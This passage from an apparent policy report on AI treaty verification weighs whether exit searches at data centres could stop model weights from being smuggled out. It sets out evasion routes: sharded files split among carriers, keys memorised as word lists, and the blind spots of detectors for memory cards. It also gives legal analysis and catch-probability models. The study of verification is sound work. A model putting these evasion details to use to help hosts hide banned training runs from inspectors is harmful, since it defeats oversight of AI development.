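The arithmetic holds only if someone can plug a drive into a machine that reads the weights at full speed, which may not be possible at a well-run site.

Many operators disable USB ports on their servers. The technician would then need a computer with a working port and access to the storage system, such as an administrator's workstation. If that computer has an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, it receives at most 125 MB per second, so copying 2.1 TB takes nearly five hours. An old USB 2.0 port writes at perhaps 35 MB per second, so the copy would take about 17 hours. Reading the copy back to check for errors would add several more hours in either case, but the total would still be well under 48 hours.

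Someone could also pull a drive out of a server, which requires no port or copying. Solidigm sells server drives of about 122 TB that fit in a coat pocket, and one could hold eight full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. However, an inventory would show that the drive was missing.

Encryption is a much better defence against a thief than against the host. A stolen server drive is useless without the key, but the host has the key, and its storage system decrypts files whenever an authorised user opens them. Encryption would therefore hardly hinder an employee acting on the host's orders.

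While a model is training, each machine holds only a slice of its weights, and many systems save the slices separately. A lone technician who took the drives from one rack might get a few percent of the model, which is worthless on its own. But an administrator can collect the slices over the internal network, which the operator built to move this kind of data quickly, and reassemble them with software that training systems already include.

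Splitting a model into pieces can even help the smuggler. *Kimi K2.7 Code*, an open model for programming, is split into 64 numbered files, the larger ones 9.81 GB each. Sixteen employees could each take four files home on a 64 GB card. If inspectors caught one of them, the rest would have an incomplete model, unless the host had given each file to two people. But using 16 or more carriers also creates at least 16 potential witnesses.

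These obstacles would stop many dishonest employees but only delay a host that controls the ports, the keys and the network. To keep the host's copying speed below 12 MB per second, someone else would have to control the routes by which data reaches a removable drive. The bandwidth caps proposed for weight enclaves limit the speed of network lines, and removable drives would need an equivalent limit.

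### Sixty drives to Malaysia

In a 2025 case, engineers carried AI data by hand, though not to escape an inspection. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, which American export controls kept it from buying at home. The engineers later took several hundred gigabytes of data back to China, including the model's parameters.

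Outlets disagree about how much data the drives held. Huang and Lin wrote that they contained 80 TB, which most naturally means the total for all 60, or about 1.3 TB per drive. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* applied the figure to each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes (4,800 TB). The first reading is far more plausible, since the largest hard drives on sale at the time held less than 40 TB. It also fits the engineers' explanation that sending the data over the internet could take months. At 100 megabits per second, 80 TB would take about two and a half months, while 4.8 petabytes would take 12 years.

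The difference between the two journeys matters most for exit searches. If "several hundred gigabytes" means 500, the engineers brought home less than a hundredth of the data they had taken in. Sixty drives are conspicuous, and the engineers had spread them over four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The model they brought home would have fitted on a single memory card. A guard watching for bulky luggage would have had a fair chance of noticing the training data on its way in, but would almost certainly have missed the model on its way out.

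The newspaper's account relies on unnamed people involved in the operation and doesn't identify the company. Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The case doesn't show how well a search would work, because there is no sign that anyone at the data center or the airport was looking for model weights. It does show that a company with a deadline and a reason for discretion considered suitcases a practical way to move data. Its engineers had also moved data this way the previous year, when they packed the drives into a single piece of luggage.

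### What people carry in their heads

Some valuable information can be taken without a drive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how a company might protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These insights are often "conceptually compact", and some of the critical knowledge is in researchers' heads. They can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen.

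This knowledge can save a great deal of computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress reduce the requirement by a factor of eight, so a result that once took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴. No single researcher knows everything a field has learned in two years. But a violator who erased a banned model could repeat the run with less computation at another site if the people who had learned from the first attempt moved there too.

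The RAND report's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the highest levels of protection, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and communication. These measures have to be in place before the knowledge spreads, and an inspector at the gate can't impose them on someone who already knows the method.

A person can also memorise a secret key. If the host has already stored an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere, only the key has to leave the building. A strong key is 32 bytes long, and a method that cryptocurrency owners use turns it into a list of 24 ordinary words, which an employee could memorise during a lunch break.

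However, memory can also help the inspectors. The technician who knows the key may remember that 10,000 chips were busy for two days on a job that nobody would discuss. An interview might uncover that knowledge, which a search can't find and the host can't erase.

### What a gate search could hold back

The size of the evidence matters less than whether the host wants to keep or destroy it. A violator carries out what it wants to keep and destroys the rest, so an exit search does not preserve an incriminating log or a long series of checkpoints. At 14.7 TB each, 28 checkpoints would fill 52 of the 8 TB drives, far too many for anyone's pockets, but the host would erase them rather than carry them out.

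That leaves the finished weights and perhaps the last full checkpoint. Either would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and the host would badly want to keep them if the run was expensive. An exit search could realistically stop only this evidence from leaving, and only if it is still in the building when the search begins.

With 48 hours of warning, a competent host would remove the drives from the facility on the first day. The search would mainly catch hosts that were slow, disorganised or unwilling to trust their own staff with the model. It could also catch employees who ran a banned job without the operator's knowledge, since they may lack access to the keys or the internal network and so need much longer to assemble a copy.

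The host has much less time to copy at a site where inspectors already work. If they can start searching within an hour of the notice, a host copying 2.1 TB at 200 MB per second would have about a third of the model on its drive when the search began. But the half-byte version would already be complete, and a smaller model could already have left the site. If a run is still going when the inspectors arrive, they have another chance to find a copy, because anyone who wants the newest checkpoint has to carry it past them.

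## Whether a search would find a small drive

An inspector may have to find a microSD card, which measures 15 by 11 millimetres, to stop someone carrying a checkpoint out of the facility. Most security equipment is built to find larger things, such as guns, knives, explosives and phones. None of the tests described below used a memory card, so their results apply to small drives only by analogy.

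Each search method has a hit rate, the share of hidden objects it finds, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people or objects that set it off. Guards can usually raise the hit rate by making the equipment more sensitive, but this also raises the false-alarm rate.

### Metal detectors

A walk-through metal detector generates a magnetic field, as NIST explains. Nearby metal disturbs the field, and the alarm sounds if the disturbance is large enough.

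*Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) sets out a US Justice Department standard with three classes of detector, for handguns, for knives and for small items. The test objects for the small-item class are a handcuff key, a stainless steel knife and a screwdriver bit. To pass, a detector must find the object that gives the weakest signal, in the position where the signal is weakest, 50 times in a row. The test is demanding, but a detector that missed 6% of the time would still pass about once in 22 attempts.

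The standard requires detectors for guns and knives to stay silent in at least 20 of 25 passes with harmless items such as glasses and a belt buckle. It has no such test for the small class, so a detector sensitive enough to find a screwdriver bit may also go off for every belt. A portable drive in a metal case might resemble the small test objects. A memory card is harder to detect because it is mostly plastic and silicon, with very little metal.

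Paulter's standard also sets requirements for machines, and a robot moves the test objects through the detector. It doesn't measure how guards perform with a queue of tired employees. The same is true of the newer standard that GlobalSpec's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) summarises.

Hand-held metal detectors work closer to the body than walk-through ones, so they can detect smaller objects and show roughly where those objects are. Guards often use them as a second step. Corrections Today (2010), a magazine for prison professionals, describes a prison officer setting off the walk-through detector and having to take off belt, handcuffs and steel-toed shoes. If the alarm continued, the officer joined a separate line for a hand-held check.

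A ferromagnetic detector senses iron and other magnetic metals. Russo and Shaffer (2015), in *Test and Evaluation of Hand-Held Cell Phone Detection Devices*, tested one at a Pennsylvania prison, where officers searched cells for hidden phones. It found the phone in 56% of cases, according to Corrections Today (2016), with false-alarm rates of 38% for permitted electronics and 76% for other objects. The test was somewhat unfair because the device is meant for searching people, not cells full of metal.

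### X-ray machines and body scanners

X-ray machines for bags measure how strongly the contents absorb the rays, so dense or metallic parts stand out. Many machines use two energies to distinguish metals from plastics and other light materials. A portable drive would probably show up as a small block of electronics, which the operator would have to pick out from chargers, headphones and power banks. A memory card would be only a speck in the image. Airport tests of these machines concentrate on weapons and explosives, and governments keep most of the results secret.

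One exception covered whole checkpoints, including the staff. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the system well, and the sample was small. Still, the screeners caught only about 4% of objects they had trained to find, which is a reason not to assume that a checkpoint works as well as its machines do in a laboratory.

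A millimetre-wave scanner sends radio waves through clothing and forms an image from the reflections. Unlike a metal detector, it can show plastic as well as metal. The ProVision, a common model, uses waves roughly 10 to 12 millimetres long, so a memory card is only about one wavelength across and would cover very little of the image.

The largest public trial took place at Hamburg airport, where over 800,000 passengers volunteered to use the scanners between September 2010 and July 2011, according to Good Morning America. Germany's interior minister praised the scanners' detection performance but decided they were not ready for general use because they raised too many false alarms. DW's *Technology trashed* cites unnamed sources who said the machines wrongly flagged as many as 49% of passengers, while 15% had prohibited items in their pockets. If those figures are right, about three in four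 alarms were false. ProPublica's *Sweating Bullets* puts the false-alarm rate at 54% and attributes this to folds in clothing, buttons and sweat.

Newer scanners probably do better, but no hit rate was published with the minister's praise, so the trial provides only half the information an inspector would need.

Pennsylvania's Graterford prison installed a millimetre-wave scanner in October 2007. According to Corrections Today, it found many kinds of non-metallic contraband, and the National Institute of Justice's *Using Technology to Make Prisons and Jails Safer* reports that it found phones on several occasions. Officials thought its main effect was to deter people from trying to bring things in. They may be right, but the evaluation didn't count what the scanner missed, and fewer finds could also mean that smugglers had learned to avoid it.

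### Detectors that look for semiconductors

The most promising instrument for finding a drive is a harmonic radar, also called a non-linear junction detector. It sends out a radio signal at one frequency and listens at a multiple of it, usually double. Perez, Mazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting the Presence of Electronic Devices in Smart Homes*, describe what an object returns as a sum:

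returned signal = a₁E + a₂E² + a₃E³ + …

where E is the signal that reaches the object and the a's depend on its material. Wood, cloth and most other everyday materials return almost only the first term, which has the original frequency. The junctions inside semiconductors also produce the second term. If E varies as cos(ωt), then E² varies as ½ + ½cos(2ωt), which contains twice the original frequency. This works even when a device is switched off or has no battery, so a drive doesn't need a radio of its own to be detectable.

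The harmonic detector did much better in the Pennsylvania prison than the ferromagnetic one. It found the phone in 94% of cases, whether the phone was on or off. The false-alarm rate was 28% for objects without electronics and 33% for permitted electronics such as televisions. It worked only within about 18 centimetres, and officers took up to seven minutes on average to find a phone in a cell. After using the detectors for another 60 days, the officers saw little value in them. They complained about the false alarms and the short range, and thought a thorough search by hand would find a phone just as quickly.

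In *Evaluating the practical range of harmonic radar to detect smart electronics*, Perez, Arguello and colleagues tested smaller objects under better conditions. In a chamber that blocks outside signals, they pointed a radar at six household devices, including a thermometer and a pedometer, and at two dummies, a cork and an empty can. They took 170 measurements per device. The radar detected all six devices every time at distances up to 5 centimetres. Over distances up to 60 centimetres, it detected the pedometer 82% of the time and one of two smart plugs 67%, but it detected the thermometer only at short range. About 5% of measurements of the dummies were false positives.

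The method may work less well in a real search than it did in these tests. Nothing stood between the radar and the devices, whereas a guard would be scanning through coats and bags. Perez and colleagues also chose a frequency close to those of Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, because devices tend to respond most strongly at frequencies they are designed to use. A memory card has no radio, so its response could be weaker.

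A portable Turkish radar detected a semiconductor target 1.85 centimetres square from more than 50 centimetres away, according to Microwaves & RF's *Harmonic Radars Search for Hidden Devices*. The target was the test object closest in size to a memory card, with about twice the area of a microSD card. The result suggests that a radar could find a card at close range, but it was reported without a hit rate or a count of false alarms.

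A bigger difficulty is that a harmonic detector reacts to electronics in general. At the end of a shift, people carry phones, watches, car keys, bank cards and electronic badges, all of which contain semiconductors. The detector would react to these too, so the guard could not tell from a reaction whether someone was carrying a drive.

### Dogs

Police dogs can search for electronics by smell. According to the American Kennel Club's *Can Dogs Detect Cybercrime*, the Connecticut State Police began training dogs for this in 2013, after a crime laboratory employee identified triphenylphosphine oxide (TPPO), a chemical whose odour is too faint for humans to smell, in storage devices. As of 2020, however, chemists had not established which odours the dogs respond to in most devices.

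Success stories from police searches don't give a hit rate, but explosives-detection dogs have been tested more strictly. *Validation of the Working Dog Advanced Threat Assessment System (WD ATAS)* (Buckley, Sharpes and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of eight US Army dog teams on potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. The handlers led their dogs along wheels of steel cans without knowing which cans held the chemical. The dogs found 219 of 265 targets, or 83%, and gave false alerts on about 6% of the other items.

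The dogs did about as well with 0.2 milligrams as with larger amounts, so a small source of odour isn't necessarily a problem. But they gave false alerts on 18% of the test gloves, possibly because the preceding training session had included no gloves. At a data center, dogs would meet many unfamiliar smells from people who had spent eight hours among electronics.

The usual benchmark for certifying detection dogs is finding at least 90% of targets with a false alert rate of at most 10%. In trials with 56 explosives-dog teams, none met it. The best eight teams found between 79% and 86% of the explosives.

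Inspectors would also struggle to get enough dogs. Phelan, in the online magazine Inverse, cites a police instructor's estimate that only one dog in 50 passes the tests to become an electronics dog. A trained dog would also respond to phones, which contain the same chemical as drives, so it would have the same problem as a harmonic detector.

### Searching by hand

A guard can pat people down, ask them to empty their pockets and search their bags. This needs no special equipment, and a guard, unlike a machine, can recognise a memory card on sight. Prisons commonly search people this way. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2014) subjects everyone who enters a federal prison, including staff, to random pat searches, and announced a trial of millimetre-wave scanners as a replacement at six sites.

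There is little good evidence on how well hand searches work. The Pennsylvania officers gave an opinion about phones in cells and weren't comparing measured results. A careful guard with several minutes per person would presumably find most portable drives but miss many memory cards, and would do worse near the end of a long shift.

| Method | What the test used | Hit rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
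| Walk-through metal detector (a requirement, not a result) | Handcuff key, small knife, screwdriver bit | 50 of 50 | No limit for this class |
| Ferromagnetic detector | Phones in prison cells | 56% | 38–76% |
| Millimetre-wave scanner | Items carried by air passengers | Unpublished | 49% or 54%, depending on the report |
| Harmonic detector | Phones in prison cells | 94% | 28–33% |
| Harmonic radar | Six household devices in a chamber | 100% up to 5 cm | 5% |
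| Dogs | Potassium chlorate in cans | 83% | 6% |
| Whole airport checkpoint | Mock explosives and weapons | 3 of 70 | Unpublished |

Inspectors could learn more from a simple experiment. They could give some volunteers drives or memory cards to hide, give others nothing, and have guards search everyone without knowing who is carrying one. With 100 hidden cards, inspectors could estimate the share that guards find to within about ten percentage points. A treaty body could run this test long before its first inspection.

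### The chance of catching a carrier

Suppose guards search a share f of the people leaving, and each search of a carrier finds the drive with probability p. If k people each carry a full copy of the model, the chance of catching at least one of them is

P(at least one caught) = 1 − (1 − fp)^k

and the chance that at least one copy gets out is

P(at least one copy out) = 1 − (fp)^k

The numbers in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured p for memory cards.

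| Share searched (f) | Success per search (p) | Carriers (k) | At least one caught | At least one copy gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone | 0.7 | 3 | 97% | 66% |
| Half | 0.7 | 3 | 73% | 96% |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| Everyone | 0.1 | 3 | 27% | 99.9% |

A search is better at exposing a violation than at containing the data. If the guards search everyone, three people each carry a copy, and each search has a 70% chance of finding the drive (p = 0.7), the guards will almost certainly catch someone, but the host will probably still get a copy out. The guards catch all three carriers in 34% of cases, one or two in 63%, and none in 3%.

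Each additional carrier makes it more likely that a copy survives, but also more likely that the inspectors find proof. A host would send several people if it wanted the model whatever the consequences, but one person or nobody if it mainly wanted to stay out of trouble. If the host instead divides the model among three people without duplicates, all three must get through, and the chance of that is only 2.7%.

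The formulas assume that the searches succeed or fail independently of each other, which is doubtful. The same guards use the same equipment on everyone, so if they can't recognise one card, they will probably miss similar ones. This correlation lowers both the chance of exposing the violation and the chance that a copy gets out. In the extreme case, the guards catch either all three carriers or none. With p = 0.7, the chance of exposure then falls from 97% to 70%, and the chance that a copy gets out falls from 66% to 30%.

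After finding one drive, guards would also search the next person more carefully, and the host might tell the remaining carriers to stay inside. Both would help contain the data if the other carriers hadn't already left.

### Nearly everyone has a phone

At most workplaces, finding a device would not be enough to identify a carrier, because nearly everyone has a phone that could hold a training log, and many phones have room for a small model. The calculation counts every device found as a carrier caught.

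If three people in a shift of 300 are carriers, and 95% of the other 297 have a phone or another storage device, guards who find every device will stop about 285 people, only about 1% of them carriers. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from finding a device, so they would have to look at what is on it. At ten minutes each, 285 devices would take more than 47 hours. Encryption could make much of that effort useless.

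A ban on bringing devices in would greatly reduce the number of innocent staff who are stopped. Suppose everyone must leave phones and drives in lockers outside, and 1% of the innocent staff forget something in a pocket. If each search has a 70% chance of finding a carrier's drive, the guards can expect to find about two carriers and three forgetful employees. About 41% of the people they stop would then be carriers, and the inspectors would have five devices to examine instead of 285.

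A ban on bringing in phones works only for people who enter after it begins. Employees already inside when inspectors arrive may have their phones with them, and the inspectors can't treat those phones as suspicious. Unless the site already had its own ban, the first shift to leave is the hardest to search, and it may also be the most likely to be carrying a drive.

Even under a ban, inspectors who found a device would still have to connect its contents to the suspected training run. The ban would give them a good reason to ask the host to unlock it, and refusing to unlock five devices found under a ban would look much worse than refusing to unlock 285 without one.

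### How long 300 people would wait

The speed of the machine limits how quickly staff can be screened. Paulter's standard requires walk-through metal detectors to be tested with passes no more than five seconds apart. A detector that took one person every five seconds would screen a shift of 300 in 25 minutes. For the ProVision body scanner, the National Institute of Justice gives a two-second scan and about eight seconds for the image, so one scanner would need at least 40 minutes for the same shift.

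A standard airport lane in the United States, with a bag X-ray and a body check, handles very roughly 150 passengers an hour. At that rate, searching 300 employees in one such lane would take two hours. Employees with lunch bags should move faster than travellers with suitcases, but looking for memory cards, which airports don't do, would probably slow the search.

| Check | Assumed time per person | Time for 300 people at one station |
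|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector, no alarms | 5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Body scanner, no alarms | 8 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Airport-style lane | 24 seconds | 2 hours |
| Thorough hand search of person and bag | 3 minutes | 15 hours |

Alarms add to this. If a body scanner flagged 49% of people, the rate given in one report from Hamburg, guards would have to pat down 147 of the 300. At one minute each, the pat-downs would take one guard almost two and a half hours, or three guards about 50 minutes.

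Adding stations shortens the queue in proportion. Four airport-style lanes would clear the shift in half an hour, which a host would find harder to call an unreasonable delay. Staggering departures would also help but needs the host's cooperation. A site with a night shift of 30 would need only a tenth of the time to search it.

If the inspectors can't have more lanes, they have to choose between searching a few people thoroughly and searching everyone quickly. Suppose four guards have one hour, or 240 minutes of searching time in total. A five-minute search with a 90% hit rate would cover 48 of the 300 people, so the chance of catching a single carrier would be 0.16 × 0.9, or about 14%. A 30-second search with a hit rate of only 30% would cover everyone and have a 30% chance of catching the carrier, leaving 90 minutes of guard time for more thorough searches of 18 people.

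## Whether hosts and their staff would accept searches

Inspectors need permission for any search, whether thorough or quick, and three parties can refuse it. The government of the inspected state can deny them access to its citizens, the company can turn them down, and a technician can decline to open her bag. They have different reasons for refusing, and consent from one doesn't bind the others.

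### What Part X asks of a state

Paragraph 41 of Part X, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional obligations on property rights or on searches and seizures. The state may also take measures needed to protect national security, but it may not use these provisions to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion by other means.

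A state can therefore refuse a particular search, but it must then give the inspectors some other evidence. If its constitution forbids inspectors from searching a technician's pockets, the state might offer camera footage of her last shift.

But paragraphs 41 and 42 cover only access inside the perimeter, so a host that refuses an exit search today does not have to offer anything in return. Negotiators could change that by extending both paragraphs to the exits. This might achieve more than an unconditional right to search, because it would also work in countries where a court would strike down such a right.

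### Warrants in the United States

Congress wrote the convention into American law in 1998. Under that act, now part of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the site's owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. A judge issues one only on probable cause, meaning sworn evidence that gives good reason to believe a violation has occurred. The warrant must list the documents, data and computers that inspectors may examine or seize. If they refuse a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant, for which it mainly has to show that the site falls under the treaty and that the inspectorate selected it by the rules.

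For an AI data center, probable cause could be hard to establish. The judge must receive appropriate evidence or reasons from the state that requested the inspection. If that state were China, it might have to reveal intelligence to the government it was accusing. No state has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so nobody knows whether a judge would grant such a warrant within the 108 hours that Part X allows before access.

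A warrant to search a data center probably wouldn't cover searches of its 300 employees. In Ybarra v. Illinois (1979), the police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, but they also searched the customers. The US Supreme Court ruled that a customer's presence in the tavern did not give the police probable cause to search him.

American courts allow airports and courthouses to screen everyone without individual suspicion, because the purpose is safety. But in Indianapolis v. Edmond (2000) the Supreme Court struck down police roadblocks whose main purpose was to find drugs. An exit search for proof of a treaty violation looks more like those roadblocks than like airport screening, especially if Congress made the violation a crime, as it did for chemical weapons.

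The 1998 act also repeats the exemption for people and private cars leaving the site. The U.S. Code lists them among the things that inspections may not cover "unless required by the Convention". A new treaty that required exit searches would therefore override a clause like this one, though it could not override the Constitution. The same list includes research data, so Congress would have to rewrite it for AI, where research data may be the evidence.

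Another provision lets the government decide when to tell the operator that a challenge inspection is coming. At a data center, a government that isn't part of the violation could wait until the inspectors are close to the gate, which would take away most of the operator's warning. A further provision lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility on national security grounds. That is hard to reconcile with Part X, which lets a state limit access but still requires it to provide some. If Congress attached the same power to an AI treaty, other states would probably claim it too, and they would be most likely to use it at the sites where the largest models are trained.

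### What employers may search

Private employers in the United States have more freedom to search staff than the government does, because the constitutional limits on searches apply to the government. A company can generally make bag checks a condition of the job and dismiss anyone who refuses. Government employers have some freedom too. In a 1989 case about drug tests for customs officers, the Supreme Court remarked that employees of the US Mint should expect routine personal searches when they leave work each day. The Mint is a good comparison for a data center, since a coin is about as easy to pocket as a memory card. But the remark was an aside, and the Mint searches its own staff to protect its own property.

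German law allows exit searches too, but puts more conditions on them. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, unless a statute or collective agreement already settles the matter. The search must also be proportionate. In 2014 the Federal Labour Court upheld bag checks on people chosen by a random generator as they left a company that handled perfume and cosmetics. In 2013 it refused to let another employer use evidence from a worker's locker, because the employer had opened the locker secretly when it could have done so in the worker's presence. An open check that treats everyone alike would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld in Germany, especially if parliament had passed a law on it.

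China's constitution forbids unlawful searches of a citizen's body. Chinese labour law allows the police to detain a manager for up to 15 days for searching workers unlawfully. No statute gives ordinary employers a general power to search people's bodies. But milder checks are common. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, has long had workers at its Chinese factories walk through metal detectors.

The Chinese state has far wider powers. Its police can issue search warrants without going to a court. If the government wanted searches by or alongside inspectors, it could therefore make them lawful quite quickly. If it opposed them, companies and their staff could hardly allow them. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. An international inspectorate may not count as such a body,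 but few managers would risk deciding that for themselves.

This difference is a problem for negotiators. If a treaty excuses each state from searches that its constitution forbids, an American judge might block searches at American sites while Chinese staff have to submit to them. China could reasonably call that unfair. Paragraph 42 would reduce the imbalance if the United States could offer a convincing alternative to the searches.

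### Disputes over paid search time

The best-known American court cases on exit searches are about wages. In *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk*, Thomas (2014) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court about warehouse workers in Nevada who packed orders for Amazon. At the end of each day they removed their wallets, keys and belts and went through metal detectors. They claimed that this took about 25 minutes and wanted to be paid for it. The court held that federal law doesn't require pay for that time, because the company had hired them to fetch and pack goods, which they could have done without any screening. The workers also argued that the company could cut the wait by adding screeners or staggering shifts. Thomas replied that they should raise this in bargaining with their employer.

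State law can be more generous to employees. In *Frlekin v. Apple Inc* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2020), California's Supreme Court ruled that Apple had to pay shop staff for the time they spent waiting to have their bags searched, because it controlled them while they waited. Managers or guards searched every bag and checked the serial numbers of employees' own Apple devices against a card. Anyone who refused could lose their job. Employees said they usually waited five to 20 minutes, and some reported waiting 45 minutes on the busiest days.

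The court found it unrealistic to expect staff to avoid the search by leaving their bags and iPhones at home, as Apple had argued they could. It noted that Apple's chief executive had called the iPhone "integral to our lives". But the court accepted that an employer may limit the bags people bring and make them keep their belongings in lockers, so a ban on phones inside a data center would probably be lawful in California.

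In February 2026, the Supreme Court of Connecticut followed the Californian approach in *Del Rio v. Amazon.com Services, Inc* and allowed no exception for very short waits. Pennsylvania and Maryland had already rejected the federal rule, according to Bare's *2nd Circuit Sends Security Wages Case to Connecticut High Court*. The Connecticut case also describes a checkpoint that worked fairly smoothly. Workers with empty pockets walked through a metal detector without stopping, those with keys or coins put them in a basket, and those with bags sent them through an X-ray machine. Even the X-ray lane took ten seconds on average in video footage from one warehouse, although one worker remembered a wait of about 20 minutes.

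Paying staff for the time they spend waiting to be searched is a small obstacle. If 300 people on a shift each wait 20 minutes, that adds up to 100 hours of wages. An 84-hour inspection covers about ten shifts, so the total is about 1,000 hours, or $60,000 at $60 an hour. That is little for the operator of a large AI data center, and a treaty could have the inspectorate pay it.

None of these courts had to decide whether the searches were lawful. The workers asked for wages, not for an end to the searches, which suggests that many American employees see a bag check as a tolerable nuisance. However, these searches were for stolen goods. Apple's check came closest to what an inspector would want, but it established only who owned a phone, not what was on it.

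### Whether consent reaches a foreign inspector

If the technician has signed a contract that lets company security search her bag, that contract probably does not let an inspector search it. In Florida v. Jimeno (1991), the US Supreme Court held that consent to a search covers what a reasonable person would have understood it to cover. Someone who lets her employer look for stolen hardware has hardly agreed that a foreign official can look for proof of a treaty violation.

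She also has more to lose. An employer that finds a drive can dismiss her, but an inspector's find could lead to a prosecution.

Leaving the search to the company's own guards may not avoid the legal limits on government searches. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), private railways tested their staff for drugs and alcohol under federal rules. The Supreme Court treated the tests as government searches because the government had required some of them and strongly encouraged the others. A court would probably treat a data center's staff searches the same way if a treaty required them. But the Supreme Court upheld the railway tests, since an impaired train driver can kill people. A government could argue that banned AI training is dangerous enough to justify a bag check, and a judge might agree.

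Phone searches would be harder to justify. Since Riley v. California (2014), American police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. A court is unlikely to give foreign inspectors more freedom to search the phone of an employee who is not accused of anything. In the European Union, consent to the use of personal data is valid only if freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer is asking. A German operator would need a law authorizing the search, because an employee's signed consent would probably not be enough.

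The most promising solution is to name the inspectorate in advance. A state could pass a law on exit searches at large AI sites, and operators could add a matching clause to their employment contracts, so that people know about the searches before they take the job. Contractors, visiting engineers and existing staff would have to agree separately.

Someone can still refuse a search at the gate. At Apple, an employee could lose her job for refusing. That threat doesn't work if her own company told her to refuse, because it won't dismiss her for obeying. Unless the law lets somebody detain her or hold her bag, she can carry a drive past the inspectors, who can only record her refusal.

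### A drive in the wrong hands

A company could accept bag checks and still object to what inspectors do with a drive they find. If they keep it, they have everything on it. The drive could hold the banned model, but it could also hold a lawful model that the company has never released, or files that a customer trusted the company to protect.

Part X deals with a similar worry about chemical samples. The host can restrict the analysis to whether certain listed chemicals are present, and inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. These rules work less well for data because, unlike a chemical sample, a drive can be copied before inspectors return it, and the company would have no way to know.

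In the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress forbade sending samples from American sites to any laboratory abroad, although the convention lets inspectors send them to laboratories that the inspectorate has designated. A host would surely protect a drive full of model weights at least as strictly, so the inspectors would probably have to examine it in the host's country.

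The company will also want to know who is on the team. Part X excludes nationals of both the accusing and the inspected state. This keeps Chinese inspectors out of an American data center if China made the accusation, but it may not reassure the company much. Most people who know how to examine a training run learned to do it at AI companies, and an inspector from France or South Korea comes from a country with an AI industry. The accusing state may also propose an observer to accompany the team. States can reject inspectors when the inspectorate first proposes them, or later, with the rejection taking effect after 30 days, but they can't remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection.

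AI companies guard some of the relevant information even from outsiders they have invited. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't publish because it is commercially sensitive. An inspector needs this information to work out whether a run exceeded a limit in FLOP. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company has also kept the right to ask its most trusted evaluators to remove details of model architecture from what they publish. A readable set of weights would reveal much of the architecture, including the number and size of the model's layers.

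### Searching the inspectors

A host that lets inspectors search its staff will want to search the inspectors in return. An inspector who gets close enough to find a memory card is also close enough to steal or plant one. The host could guard against planted evidence by searching inspectors when they arrive, and against theft by searching them when they leave. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already forbids inspectors to take devices or data away from sites where they oversee training, but the host would have little faith in this ban if it could never check that inspectors obeyed it.

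The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, which form Part II of the annex, give inspectors much of the protection that diplomats have.

| What the host might want to check | Protection under Part II | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector's body and clothing | The same inviolability as a diplomat | Search only with consent |
| Notes, letters and records | Inviolable | Nothing without consent |
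| Approved equipment | Inviolable, subject to the host's right to check it | Confirm at the point of entry that each item is what the inspectorate approved, and exclude any that isn't |
| Personal luggage | No explicit exemption from inspection | Unclear |
| The observer's equipment | None of the protection for approved equipment | More than with the inspectors' equipment |

It is unclear whether the host may search inspectors' luggage. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations exempts a diplomat's luggage from inspection unless there are serious grounds for suspicion, but Part II borrows only some of the convention's rules and doesn't refer to the article containing this one. The host could therefore argue that it may open the bags. The inspectorate would answer that the bags contain papers, which the host may not read.

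The rules on equipment suit an AI inspection better. The inspectorate keeps the equipment in its own custody, protects it against alteration and attaches proof of its approval. The host can then compare each item with its description when it enters or leaves the country. This check confirms that a camera is the approved one, but it doesn't show whether somebody has copied a model onto its memory.

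The host has other ways to control what the inspectors take away. It may watch everything they do, have its own staff take the photographs they request, and demand copies of the data they gather. At the end of the inspection, the inspectors must give the host a list of the samples, copies and other material that will leave the site. These rules help against carelessness and open disputes, but they don't stop an inspector from hiding a memory card in their clothing or shoes.

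Inspectors are free to walk through a metal detector voluntarily. Their immunities exist to serve the convention, not to benefit them personally, so it would make sense for the inspectorate to decide for the whole team whether to accept screening. A host could try to invoke its safety rules, which inspectors must observe, but a check for stolen data isn't really a safety measure.

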